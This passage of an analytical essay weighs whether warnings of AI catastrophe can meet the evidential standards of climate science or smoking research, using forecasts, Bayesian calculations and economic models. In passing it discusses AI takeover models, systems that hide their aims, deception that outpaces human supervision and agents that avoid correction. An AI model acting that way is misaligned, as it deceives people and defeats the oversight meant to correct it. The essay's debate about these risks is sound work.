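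Kovarik and colleagues present this as a possibility and do not prove it. Their demand for a rigorous solution is stricter than anything in climate science. Climate modellers run an approximate model of the atmosphere on a computer and compare the results with measurements. Kovarik and colleagues accept that an unsolvable model could still be useful for experiments, so their argument is mainly about what people can prove on paper.

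Simplification can also succeed unexpectedly. The atmosphere is complicated, but Charney's group could estimate the warming by dividing one number by another, because a planet's incoming and outgoing energy must eventually balance. Nobody has found or ruled out a similar shortcut for the behaviour of a very capable AI. Kovarik and colleagues themselves suggest splitting the question into independent parts, each with a manageable model. That would suit the four-part catastrophe claim, and it resembles the IPCC's practice of grading linked findings separately.

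### Ground sloths and the models people built

A commenter in *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* uses an animal story to argue that the standard can't be met. The commenter imagines somebody ten million years ago who claims that the descendants of chimpanzees might one day threaten the descendants of ground sloths. (Humans actually share an ancestor with chimpanzees.) The two animals live on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee, and there is no trend of apes killing more and more sloths. The person could defend the claim only with speculative stories, such as one in which the apes' descendants invent weapons, and the commenter doubts that Cowen would count these as a mathematical model.

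The story shows that a true warning can come long before any model that could support it, but not that warnings without models are usually true. The commenter chose the sloths knowing what happened to them. Ten million years ago, somebody could have told equally imaginative stories about thousands of other pairs of species, and nearly all would have been wrong.

The observer's date also matters. An observer 20,000 years ago could have watched people kill large animals with spears, and might have learned that many of Australia's largest animals had already disappeared. This would have been evidence about the sloths' future, even with the cause of the Australian extinctions in doubt. AI researchers today are closer to that observer than to the one ten million years ago, because they can study early versions of the technology they are worried about.

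In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans* (2023), a Marginal Revolution post from the month before the podcast, Cowen asked for a model with two assumptions. The first was that people choose how ruthless to make the AI agents that work for them. The second was that people can, at least for a while, control those agents through contracts and incentives, as employers do with staff.

The most formal of the replies, *A basic economics style model of AI existential risk*, starts from a standard textbook market. Each consumer owns some goods, trades at the going prices and buys the best bundle they can afford. Prices settle where demand for each good equals the amount that exists. The paper then replaces one consumer with a superintelligent AI, which can kill all the others before trade begins and take what they own.

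The theorem is that there is always an equilibrium in which the AI kills everybody, and that no other equilibrium is better for the AI. Suppose grain is the only good, and the AI and nine people own 10 tonnes each. The AI can consume 10 tonnes if it spares the people and all 100 tonnes if it kills them. With many goods, peaceful trade can give the AI a better mixture than it started with, but never more of any good than exists, and killing everybody gives it all of every good.

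The author admits that adding the option to kill "feels almost like cheating", and that the model does not address whether an AI could do it. The model also leaves out production, and one reader pointed out that living people could make things for the AI, which might leave it better off than it would be alone. By the standards of Kovarik and colleagues, the model is solvable but uninformative, because killing everybody is a ready-made action like the one labelled "harm". It also lacks both of Cowen's assumptions. Sceptics do have to say which step of the model they reject. They might think that AI will lack the power, that its designers will give it safer goals, or that it will not pursue goals in this way. The author ends by asking sceptics to show their own models.

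Another reader wrote a small simulation in which AI systems at first become better aligned with human aims, then quickly become less aligned once their skill at deception exceeds people's ability to supervise them. The reader called the simulation too simple to be strong evidence, and reports that Cowen agreed and thought it was cool but "not actual evidence".

Others thought Cowen's demand was the wrong one. In a comment that appears in *All of Joe Brenton's Comments + Replies*, Samuel Dylan Martin argues that a suitable model may already exist in MTAIR, a project that sets out the causal steps to catastrophe and makes each depend on the one before. Martin would use explicit models for the technical steps and expert judgement or war games for the political ones. Nobody has a mathematical model of whether China and the United States will fight over Taiwan, and even the COVID models Cowen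 cited as an example combined a simple model of infection with much shakier assumptions about how the public would behave. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum went further and called any mathematical model at this stage a "pretense of knowledge".

A more promising suggestion in the same discussion concerned self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and the improved version makes further improvements. The commenter compared two existing systems that use their own output. In the video game *Factorio*, mining machines supply the materials for more mining machines, and their number grows exponentially until they cover all the ore. A compiler, which translates code into a form that computers can run, can also produce a faster version of itself, but the gains soon run out. Whether AI is more like the mining machines or the compiler depends on how much improvement each extra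 unit of effort produces, which people can measure now. The commenter also proposed that a model needs more work if it implies that a self-improving AI should have killed everyone in 1982. This test checks a model of the future against the past, as Hausfather and colleagues did for climate, but it can only expose models that predict disaster too early.

### How much missing evidence should lower belief

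AI pessimists have so far produced nothing like the convergence of evidence in climate science. How much this should count against them depends on how likely it is that such evidence would exist by now if they were right.

In the example of the damp ceiling, the water meter stays still 10 per cent of the time if there is a leak and 90 per cent of the time if there is none. Finding it still therefore multiplies the odds of a leak by 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one-ninth. This lowers them from 1:4 to 1:36, a probability of 1/37, or about 3 per cent. But if the house has no meter, the lack of a reading leaves the odds at 1:4.

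In general, let *a* be the chance that the evidence would exist by now if the claim is true, and *b* the chance that it would exist if the claim is false. The chances that it would be missing are then 1 − *a* and 1 − *b*, so its absence multiplies the odds that the claim is true by (1 − *a*) ÷ (1 − *b*). All the values below are illustrative, not measured.

Suppose someone starts with a 10 per cent belief in an AI catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 9 (0.111). A critic who thinks a true warning would almost certainly have gathered convergent evidence by now sets *a* at 0.95 and *b* at 0.01. The absence of that evidence multiplies the odds by 0.05 ÷ 0.99 = 0.0505, lowering them to 0.0056 and the probability to about 0.6 per cent. A pessimist who thinks hardly any warning about an unbuilt technology could have such evidence, true or not, sets *a* at 0.02 and *b* at 0.001. The multiplier is then 0.98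 ÷ 0.999 = 0.981, so the odds fall only to 0.109 and the probability to 9.8 per cent.

Evidence about precursor failures is easier to obtain. If the chance of having seen at least one by now is 60 per cent when the claim is true and 20 per cent when it is false, seeing none multiplies the odds by 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. Starting from odds of 1 to 9, that gives 1 to 18, or a probability of about 5 per cent. Seeing at least one multiplies the starting odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3, which gives 3 to 9, or 25 per cent.

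| Evidence | *a* | *b* | Belief if it is absent | Belief if it is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence, as the critic sees it | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.6% | 91% |
| Convergence, as the pessimist sees it | 0.02 | 0.001 | 9.8% | 69% |
| Precursor failures | 0.6 | 0.2 | 5.3% | 25% |

The critic and the pessimist agree that convergent evidence is missing, but their estimates differ by more than a factor of ten because they disagree about when it should have appeared. The pessimist has the better case. Much of the climate evidence took decades of visible warming to accumulate, so the critic's 0.95 is far too high for a technology that nobody has built. Even a value of 0.4, with *b* still at 0.01, would give a multiplier of 0.6 ÷ 0.99 = 0.61 and leave the belief at 6.3 per cent. The premise that true and false warnings are equally certain to fail is therefore close to correct for the full climate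 standard, but wrong for precursor failures, where a true warning is more likely to pass than a false one.

Disagreement about *a* and *b* also fits the way people argue about AI. *Why They Disagree* found that the opposing sides mostly differ over forecasts and causes, and rarely over current facts. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree about the current state of the technology but disagree about whether people could recover from its failures. Someone who expects recoverable failures should expect several small ones before any large one, while someone who thinks the first serious failure will be unrecoverable should expect fewer warnings and so learn less from their absence.

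### Claims that no observation can lower

Critics are suspicious of the low value of *a* that protects the pessimist. When critics cite the record of earlier technologies, pessimists can answer that superintelligence is unlike any of them. When critics name an obstacle to an AI takeover, pessimists can answer that a clever enough system would find a way round it. If critics point out that today's systems behave well, pessimists can answer that these systems may be too weak to be dangerous or may be hiding their aims. Any one of these answers could be right, but together they can excuse the pessimists' claim from every test. Critics call such a claim self-sealing, because people would go on believing it just as firmly if it were false.

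Ben Garfinkel (bgarfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum) points out that people who study existential risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. He suggests that someone first hearing of a possible catastrophe might reasonably give it about a 10 per cent chance. If that estimate is well calibrated, research that settled the question would have a 90 per cent chance of showing that the catastrophe won't happen. Risks that researchers can study will therefore mostly drop off the list, while those they cannot study stay at 10 per cent. AI could rank high partly because it is hard to study, even if no evidence has raised its estimated risk.

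If seeing a failure would raise belief, then not seeing one has to lower it. In the precursor example, the overall chance of seeing a failure is (0.1 × 0.6) + (0.9 × 0.2) = 0.24. Belief therefore has a 24 per cent chance of rising to 25 per cent and a 76 per cent chance of falling to 5.3 per cent. The weighted average is (0.24 × 25) + (0.76 × 5.3), or about 10 per cent, which is the starting belief. A pessimist who says that the lack of failures means nothing is setting *a* equal to *b*, and so cannot treat a failure as confirmation.

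The main danger is changing the numbers after seeing the result. Suppose a pessimist expects precursor failures with *a* at 0.6, sees none, and then decides that *a* should have been 0.2 because a deceptive AI would have hidden them. The multiplier becomes 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1, and the belief stays at 10 per cent when it should have fallen to about 5. If a failure had appeared, the same person would have kept the 0.6 and moved to 25 per cent, so their belief could rise but never fall.

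Defenders of the AI warnings can make them testable by saying in advance what people should see before a catastrophe. They might predict, for example, that as AI agents do longer tasks with less supervision, more of them will try to avoid correction during ordinary use. They would need to give a date, define what counts, and say how far their belief would drop if careful searches found nothing. The definition matters because researchers have already reported deception in laboratory tests, and without one, either side could decide afterwards whether those results count.

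People who worry about AI have had this idea since at least 2013, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early organisation in the field, published *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. According to the announcement, *New report*, the paper proposed formalising theories of rapid self-improvement and stating how each relates to historical experience, so that evidence could rule some out. The announcement describes this method as tentative, and Cowen's challenge ten years later suggests that it had produced nothing that persuaded him.

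Predictions of this kind can test whether AI becomes far more capable, whether its aims go wrong, and to some extent whether people can correct it, but not whether a failure of control would lead to extinction. Using the invented figures from earlier, certainty about the first three of the claim's four parts would raise the probability of catastrophe from 9 to 50 per cent, and that 50 per cent would still be based only on argument.

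## Deciding what a failure to meet the standard shows

A critic can accept that nobody could have gathered climate-style evidence about an unbuilt machine and still think that the pessimists have lost the argument. A householder without a water meter has a good excuse for not taking a reading, but still does not know whether a pipe is leaking. On this view, a claim that the standard cannot assess is uncertain, whatever the reason, and anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 or 30 per cent is giving a figure that they have not measured.

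This critic objects that nothing justified a belief of 10 per cent in the first place. The objection does not depend on the missing evidence lowering anyone's belief, which it could hardly do with the pessimist's figures in the earlier calculation.

### Three routes to a probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right: counting past cases, calculating from a theory, or relying on personal judgement.

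Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class, and choosing a different group might change the answer by 20 per cent. Political events are harder to classify. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, points out that a Greek exit from the euro would have had no precedent, but forecasters could still have treated it as a failed negotiation or a forced change of currency. For extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps to estimate whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

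A theory can sometimes replace the missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike big enough to end civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know roughly how frequency falls as energy rises. As an invented example, suppose impacts of a certain energy happen once a century and become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in energy. An impact 1,000 times as energetic would then happen about once in 100,000 years. Data from nuclear weapons tests help scientists work out how large an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide.

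Nobody has anything like this for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing a human-level system would need by assuming that it must match the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption much shakier than the asteroid ones. These estimates also concern only when capable systems might arrive, not how likely we are to lose control of them.

The only remaining basis for these forecasts is judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers", and their main evidence is that the probabilities differ so much.

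### The 2022 forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were either specialists in AI and other dangers or "superforecasters", people with a history of accurate predictions, mostly about near-term politics and economics. They made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. The organisers could not check forecasts about 2100 in time to reward accuracy, so they rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

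In answer to one question, AI experts and superforecasters estimated how likely AI was to reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100. The median estimate was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more, and a quarter said 0.25 per cent or less. Among superforecasters, the upper quartile was 1 per cent, and the lower quartile was too close to zero to be visible on a graph. The AI experts' upper quartile was therefore at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower quartile.

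Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after months of argument neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, because no outcome would arrive soon enough to prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried everybody else was.

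Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer. That judgement is a little harsh, because some of the reasons distinguished between extinction and lesser catastrophes. According to Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, some participants argued that extinction was less likely because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. The forecasts reflect this distinction. AI experts gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, four times their figure for extinction. Superforecasters gave 2.13 per cent, more than five times theirs. Both groups were reasoning about the question, although their reasoning could not settle how large the risk was.

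### Whether a track record could settle it

If the experts and the superforecasters disagree, it seems natural to trust whichever group has been right about other things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be resolved. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6 per cent chance and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across this and three other tests of AI, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

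The experts were therefore less wrong about AI progress, but over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. The most accurate individuals did not share a view about existential risk, and the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term dangers were all close to zero.

Underestimating AI progress should still somewhat affect a forecast of extinction. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that cheap AI able to replace human labour had arrived by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 per cent. Even when both groups assumed the same progress, their estimates differed by a factor of six, so most of their disagreement was about what capable systems would do and how people would respond.

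Narayanan and Kapoor argue that checking past forecasts could never reveal who exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict different sets of events. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, and both forecasters know them exactly. F reports the true probabilities, and G does the same except that G reports 1 per cent whenever the true figure is lower. For an event with a true chance of one in a million, G's forecast is 10,000 times too high.

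Suppose a judge uses the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Only about one event in 100 has a true chance below 1 per cent, and on those events F's average lead is roughly 0.01. Over all events the lead is therefore about 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per forecast. Luck also moves the average score, by about √(0.1 ÷ *N*) after *N* forecasts:

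- After a million forecasts, luck moves the average by about 0.0003, three times F's lead.
- After a hundred million, it moves the average by about 0.00003, a third of F's lead, and the judge can begin to tell that F is better.

With the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, F's lead is only about 0.000001, so the judge needs about a trillion forecasts to detect it.

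These figures depend on comparing overall scores on different events. A judge who looked only at G's 1 per cent forecasts would catch the error much sooner. In a million forecasts, G would raise about 10,000 to 1 per cent. If those forecasts were right, about 100 of the events would happen. Their true chances average 0.5 per cent, so only about 50 would, and luck would almost never produce such a large gap. Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call this kind of exaggeration "empirically undetectable". But the quicker check needs thousands of forecasts of rare events whose outcomes are known, and even then nobody could know whether skill at predicting bank failures, for example, carries over to predicting human extinction.

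They suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who think AI is powerful tend to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophe may be more likely to take up forecasting. They set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict AI. That may be a fair rule for policy, but it cannot show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

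### Newer surveys

The tournament ended before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their answers from May and June of this year. The institute asked about the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the same threshold as in one of the 2022 questions, but it asked separately about slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

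| Forecasters | Outcome caused by AI by 2100 | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2.13% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2% |
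| Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | Over 10% of people die within five years | 10% |

The 2026 figures come from a different panel and depend on assumptions about progress, so the table cannot show whether experts have become more or less worried. It does show that the estimates depend heavily on how capable AI becomes. The median is five times as high in the rapid scenario, where AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work, as in the slow scenario, where it is only a capable assistant.

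Superforecasters take some dangers from AI seriously. They gave a 70 per cent chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, while experts gave 62 per cent. Some members of the panel expected such an event to prompt protective measures before a much larger disaster could happen.

Panel members have changed their minds about capability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is comparable to credit cards and 8 to electricity. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. New results can change people's views about progress within a year, whereas four months of argument in 2022 barely changed anyone's views about extinction.

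Even on questions about progress, the experts remain very uncertain. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of hard questions in mathematics.

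### What 81 peer-reviewed papers contain

Surveys collect opinions, but Cowen asked for peer-reviewed research. In September 2024, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched for it in Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic publications, and found 233 entries on AI and existential risk. They removed duplicates, which left 188, then cut these to 110 by reading the abstracts and to 81 by reading the full papers. At least two of the three reviewers read each one.

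The reviewers found many bold claims with little support. Papers often calculated a probability or a date for the arrival of dangerous AI, and the reviewers think such numbers make speculation look objective. One paper argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Another put the chance of human-level AI within a few years at 5 per cent and assumed that such a system would immediately be an existential danger. Almost none of the papers discussed the money, chips, data centres and politics that AI development depends on.

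The review weakens Cowen's test as well as the pessimists' case. Bareis and colleagues found most of the papers speculative, even though all of them had passed peer review and a worried researcher could cite them as the literature Cowen says is missing. Climate science persuades people because its separate measurements agree, and publishing more papers that share the same assumptions cannot produce that kind of agreement.

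The reviewers also want policymakers to pay more attention to present harms and to the power of large technology companies, and they judged the papers by interpretation, without a numerical scale. Their search came too early to include much of the experimental work on deception and reward hacking that Uuk and colleagues later rated as weak but not worthless. The review is good evidence that the theoretical literature of 2024 could not support a precise probability, but weaker evidence about what researchers know now.

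### What uncertainty does to an estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against treating anyone's estimate of the risk, whether 3 or 30 per cent, as a measurement. Some people go on to conclude that the risk must be small, a step Alexander criticises in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth. Having no idea what was about to happen would not reassure anyone.

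Alexander considers several ways to rescue the step. One is that things hardly ever wipe out humanity, so the risk should be presumed low until somebody proves otherwise. He answers that none of about a hundred major inventions has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near zero, but that more intelligent human species have replaced less intelligent ones about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that AI has no proper reference class. If they are right, pessimists cannot use the replaced species as evidence, nor can sceptics use the harmless inventions.

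Another way is to list a hundred possible futures and give extinction one chance in a hundred. This fails because the answer depends on how finely someone divides the list. For example, dividing friendly aliens into scientists, missionaries and traders does not make the ship any safer.

Alexander's rule for total ignorance has a similar fault. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent. But suppose they know nothing about three statements: that AI will kill everyone, that it will make everyone rich, and that it will make little difference. At most one can be true, yet the rule gives them a total probability of 150 per cent. The IPCC avoids this mistake because its rules forbid using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

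Ignorance therefore widens the range of reasonable estimates without moving its middle to zero or a half. It does make extreme estimates less extreme. Suppose a sceptic has an argument that puts the risk at 0.1 per cent, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the argument is mistaken, in which case they would estimate the risk at 10 per cent. Their overall estimate should be (0.9 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 10) = 1.09 per cent, about 11 times the original figure. If a pessimist's argument puts the risk at 95 per cent, and they think there is a 20 per cent chance that it is mistaken, in which case they would also estimate 10 per cent, their overall estimate should be (0.8 × 95) + (0.2 × 10) = 78 per cent.

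The total depends heavily on the fallback. If the sceptic would fall back on 1 per cent, the total is only 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.19 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the fallback is one more guess, but a sceptic who leaves it out is assuming that their own argument cannot be wrong.

Defenders of forecasting add that even a rough number is more useful than a phrase such as "distant possibility", because others can check whether it is consistent with the forecaster's other beliefs and track how it changes. Suppose one person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and another at 10 per cent. The first sees a 2 per cent chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will black out a whole country within five years, and says that such an attack would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 1 per cent. The second sees a 50 per cent chance of an attack and says that it would raise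 their estimate to 12 per cent. An attack would shrink the difference between their estimates from a hundredfold to twelvefold. If five years passed without one, the second person should lower their estimate to 8 per cent, since (0.5 × 12) + (0.5 × 8) = 10. The estimates are still guesses, but both people have committed to revising them in light of what happens.

### Belief, plausibility and a half-seen die

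A single probability cannot show how much of it comes from evidence. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, therefore recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it will not. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) The mathematics comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, an established method for reasoning with incomplete evidence.

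In Lohn's example, someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. How strongly should that person expect a star on the next roll?

- *Belief* counts only the evidence in favour. One side in six definitely has a star, so the belief is 1/6, or about 17 per cent.
- *Plausibility* is what remains after removing the evidence against. Two sides are definitely blank, so the plausibility is 4/6, or about 67 per cent.
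- The difference, 3/6, is ignorance.

To get a single probability, the person has to assume something about the hidden sides. If they resemble the visible ones, a third of them have stars and the probability is 1/3. If each hidden side is equally likely to be a star or a blank, the expected number of stars is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, and the probability is 2.5 ÷ 6, or about 42 per cent. Two careful people could give these different answers after seeing the same three sides.

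Lohn uses this to reinterpret a real disagreement between a group of AI sceptics, who put the risk at 0.1 per cent, and a concerned group, who put it at 25 per cent. He divides each opinion into certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance, which add up to 1. He then calculates the probability of catastrophe by dividing the first value by the sum of the first two. The sceptics' values might be 0.0005, 0.4995 and 0.5, which give 0.0005 ÷ (0.0005 + 0.4995) = 0.001. The concerned group's might be 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998, which give 0.0005 ÷ (0.0005 + 0.0015) = 0.25. With these values, both groups see equally little evidence for catastrophe, and their probabilities differ by a factor of 250 only because the sceptics see much more evidence against it.

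This is mathematically possible, but Lohn doubts that it describes the two groups. The concerned people were impressed that more intelligent species had driven others extinct, and the sceptics were impressed that sweeping changes tend to be slow, so they probably disagreed about the evidence on both sides. The example also shows a weakness in his formula, which leaves out ignorance, so somebody who admits to knowing almost nothing can still end up with a probability of 25 per cent.

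Combining experts' beliefs is harder still, because the result depends on what each expert meant by the remainder. Suppose two independent experts are 15 and 20 per cent certain of catastrophe. If the remainder is ignorance, their combined belief is 1 − (0.85 × 0.8), or 32 per cent, because each adds some evidence for catastrophe and neither has any against it. If the remainder is instead certainty that there will be no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2 per cent and another gives 3 per cent. Lohn admits that the methods can produce strange results and that experts may be no better at judging belief than probability. Asking the extra questions is still worthwhile, because "15 per cent" alone does not show whether the other 85 per cent is ignorance or belief that there will be no catastrophe.

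Someone who is confident of doom needs a high belief, and so needs strong evidence for all four parts of the catastrophe claim. To reach 90 per cent overall, each part would have to be about 97 per cent likely, since 0.974⁴ is about 0.9. Only the evidence about capability comes close to that. Someone who is confident of safety needs a low plausibility, and so needs strong evidence against at least one part. A sceptic who accepts that very capable systems are coming, but puts the total risk at one in a million, has to give the other three parts a probability of about 1 per cent each or show that one of them is nearly impossible, and nobody has strong enough evidence to justify either.

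The sceptic has an easier task, because small doubts about several steps compound. Someone who gives each of those three parts a 10 per cent chance gets 0.1 per cent for all three together, while someone who gives each 67 per cent gets 30 per cent. Present evidence is too limited to show that either person is unreasonable.

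## Using smoking and lung cancer as the benchmark instead

Scientists concluded that smoking causes lung cancer after studying thousands of patients and arguing at length about what else could explain the link. They had no theory like the one Charney's group had, and no model that could forecast anything. Someone who thinks the climate standard is unfair to warnings about AI might therefore prefer the smoking standard.

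### The hospital comparison of 1950

Recorded lung cancer deaths in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors thought better diagnosis explained the rise, while others suspected car exhaust, dust from tarred roads, or tobacco. German-language studies of 1939 and 1943 had already compared the smoking histories of patients and healthy people, but according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, English-speaking scientists rarely cited them until much later.

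The physician Richard Doll and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill made a larger comparison in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950). Interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients from 20 London hospitals. For each one, they questioned another patient of the same sex and age group, usually in the same hospital, who had a disease other than cancer. Anyone who had smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year counted as a smoker.

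| Group | Patients | Non-smokers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with lung cancer | 649 | 2 | 0.3% |
| Men without cancer | 649 | 27 | 4.2% |
| Women with lung cancer | 60 | 19 | 31.7% |
| Women without cancer | 60 | 32 | 53.3% |

Nearly all the men smoked, so the difference between the two groups looks small. An odds ratio shows it more clearly, and for a rare disease it is roughly the number of times that smoking multiplies the risk. There were 647 smokers and 2 non-smokers among the men with lung cancer, or 323.5 to 1, and 622 smokers and 27 non-smokers among the men without cancer, or about 23 to 1. Dividing 323.5 by 23 gives an odds ratio of about 14. If just one more of the cancer patients had been a non-smoker, the ratio would have been about 9, so the exact figure is unreliable. But chance alone would produce so large a difference less than once in a million times. The smokers with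 lung cancer also smoked more heavily, with 26 per cent having at least 25 cigarettes a day, against 13.5 per cent of the smokers without cancer.

The interviewers almost always knew which patients had cancer, and could have exaggerated those patients' smoking without meaning to. Doll and Hill checked for this by looking at 209 people who the interviewers had wrongly believed had lung cancer. If expectations were distorting the records, these people should have looked like heavy smokers too, but their habits matched those of the other patients without lung cancer.

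Doll and Hill concluded that smoking was an important factor in causing lung cancer. The smoking came first, so the cancer could not have caused it, and they could not think of anything that would lead people both to smoke and to develop the disease 20 to 50 years later. They wrote "we have no evidence" about which substance in the smoke was responsible.

### Doctors, mice and a committee

Critics distrusted studies that began with sick people and asked about their past, so Doll and Hill questioned healthy people and followed them over time. They assembled a group of 40,701 British doctors, according to *Epidemiological science and cancer control*, and published their first results in 1954. By 1964, the cigarette smokers in the group were dying of lung cancer at about 20 times the rate of the non-smokers.

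Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn ran a similar study for the American Cancer Society. Over 44 months, lung cancer killed 12.8 of every 100,000 men a year among the 32,392 who had never smoked, and 127.2 among the 63,332 who had smoked only cigarettes, a rate about 10 times as high. Such studies have to be huge because a group of 1,000 smokers would have had only about one lung cancer death a year.

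The statistician Joseph Berkson objected that the non-smokers who joined these studies might have been unusually healthy at the start. If so, the gap between smokers and non-smokers should have narrowed over the years. *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) recounts that it widened instead. This result had a high likelihood ratio because it was much more likely if smoking caused cancer than if Berkson was right.

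Laboratory evidence was weaker. In 1953, Time's *Beyond Any Doubt* reported that Ernst Wynder, Evarts Graham and their assistant Adele Croninger had produced cancer in mice by painting the animals' backs with tar from a machine that smoked thousands of cigarettes. Graham said this proved "beyond any doubt" that something in cigarette smoke can cause cancer. The claim was fair, but mouse skin is a poor substitute for a human lung. Researchers who applied smoke or tar to animals' lungs and airways failed to produce lung tumours, except possibly in dogs.

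Korteweg (1956), in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations*, argued that nobody would ever be able to prove mathematically that smoking causes lung cancer. Korteweg proposed that before acting, people should instead require strong signs that smoking was an important cause and good reason to think a different main cause was highly improbable.

The US Surgeon General, Luther Terry, asked a committee of ten scientists to review the evidence. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* (Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta, 2006) describes how carefully he protected the committee from charges of bias. Its members came from a list of about 150 people who had taken no public position on smoking, and several organisations, including the tobacco industry's own institute, could veto any name. The committee had 29 studies that looked back at patients' smoking habits and seven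 that followed people over time, and all 36 linked smoking to lung cancer. Across the seven that followed people over time, cigarette smokers had 10.8 times the risk of non-smokers. In 1964 the committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, and that the data on women, though less extensive, pointed the same way.

It was more cautious about other cancers. The middle column below gives the combined odds ratios that Parascandola and colleagues calculated from the patient studies available to the committee. The next column gives the average risk ratio from the studies that followed people over time.

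| Cancer | Odds ratio, studies of patients | Risk ratio, forward-looking studies | Did the 1964 committee call smoking a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 5.4 | 10.8 | Yes |
| Larynx | 4.5 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Oesophagus | 2.4 | 3.4 | No |
| Bladder | 2.3 | 1.9 | No |

Scientists now accept that smoking causes all four cancers. The Surgeon General's 1982 report accepted that it causes cancer of the oesophagus, but still not of the bladder. So a true claim could still fail this benchmark 18 years later, even with hundreds of cases to study, only because the effect was smaller.

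### Fisher's hidden trait

R. A. Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, thought that public health officials were treating a correlation as a cause. In letters he reprinted in the pamphlet *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (1959), Fisher suggested that genes might affect both how likely people are to smoke and how likely they are to get lung cancer. In that case, smokers would have more cancer even if smoking were harmless, and quitting would not protect them.

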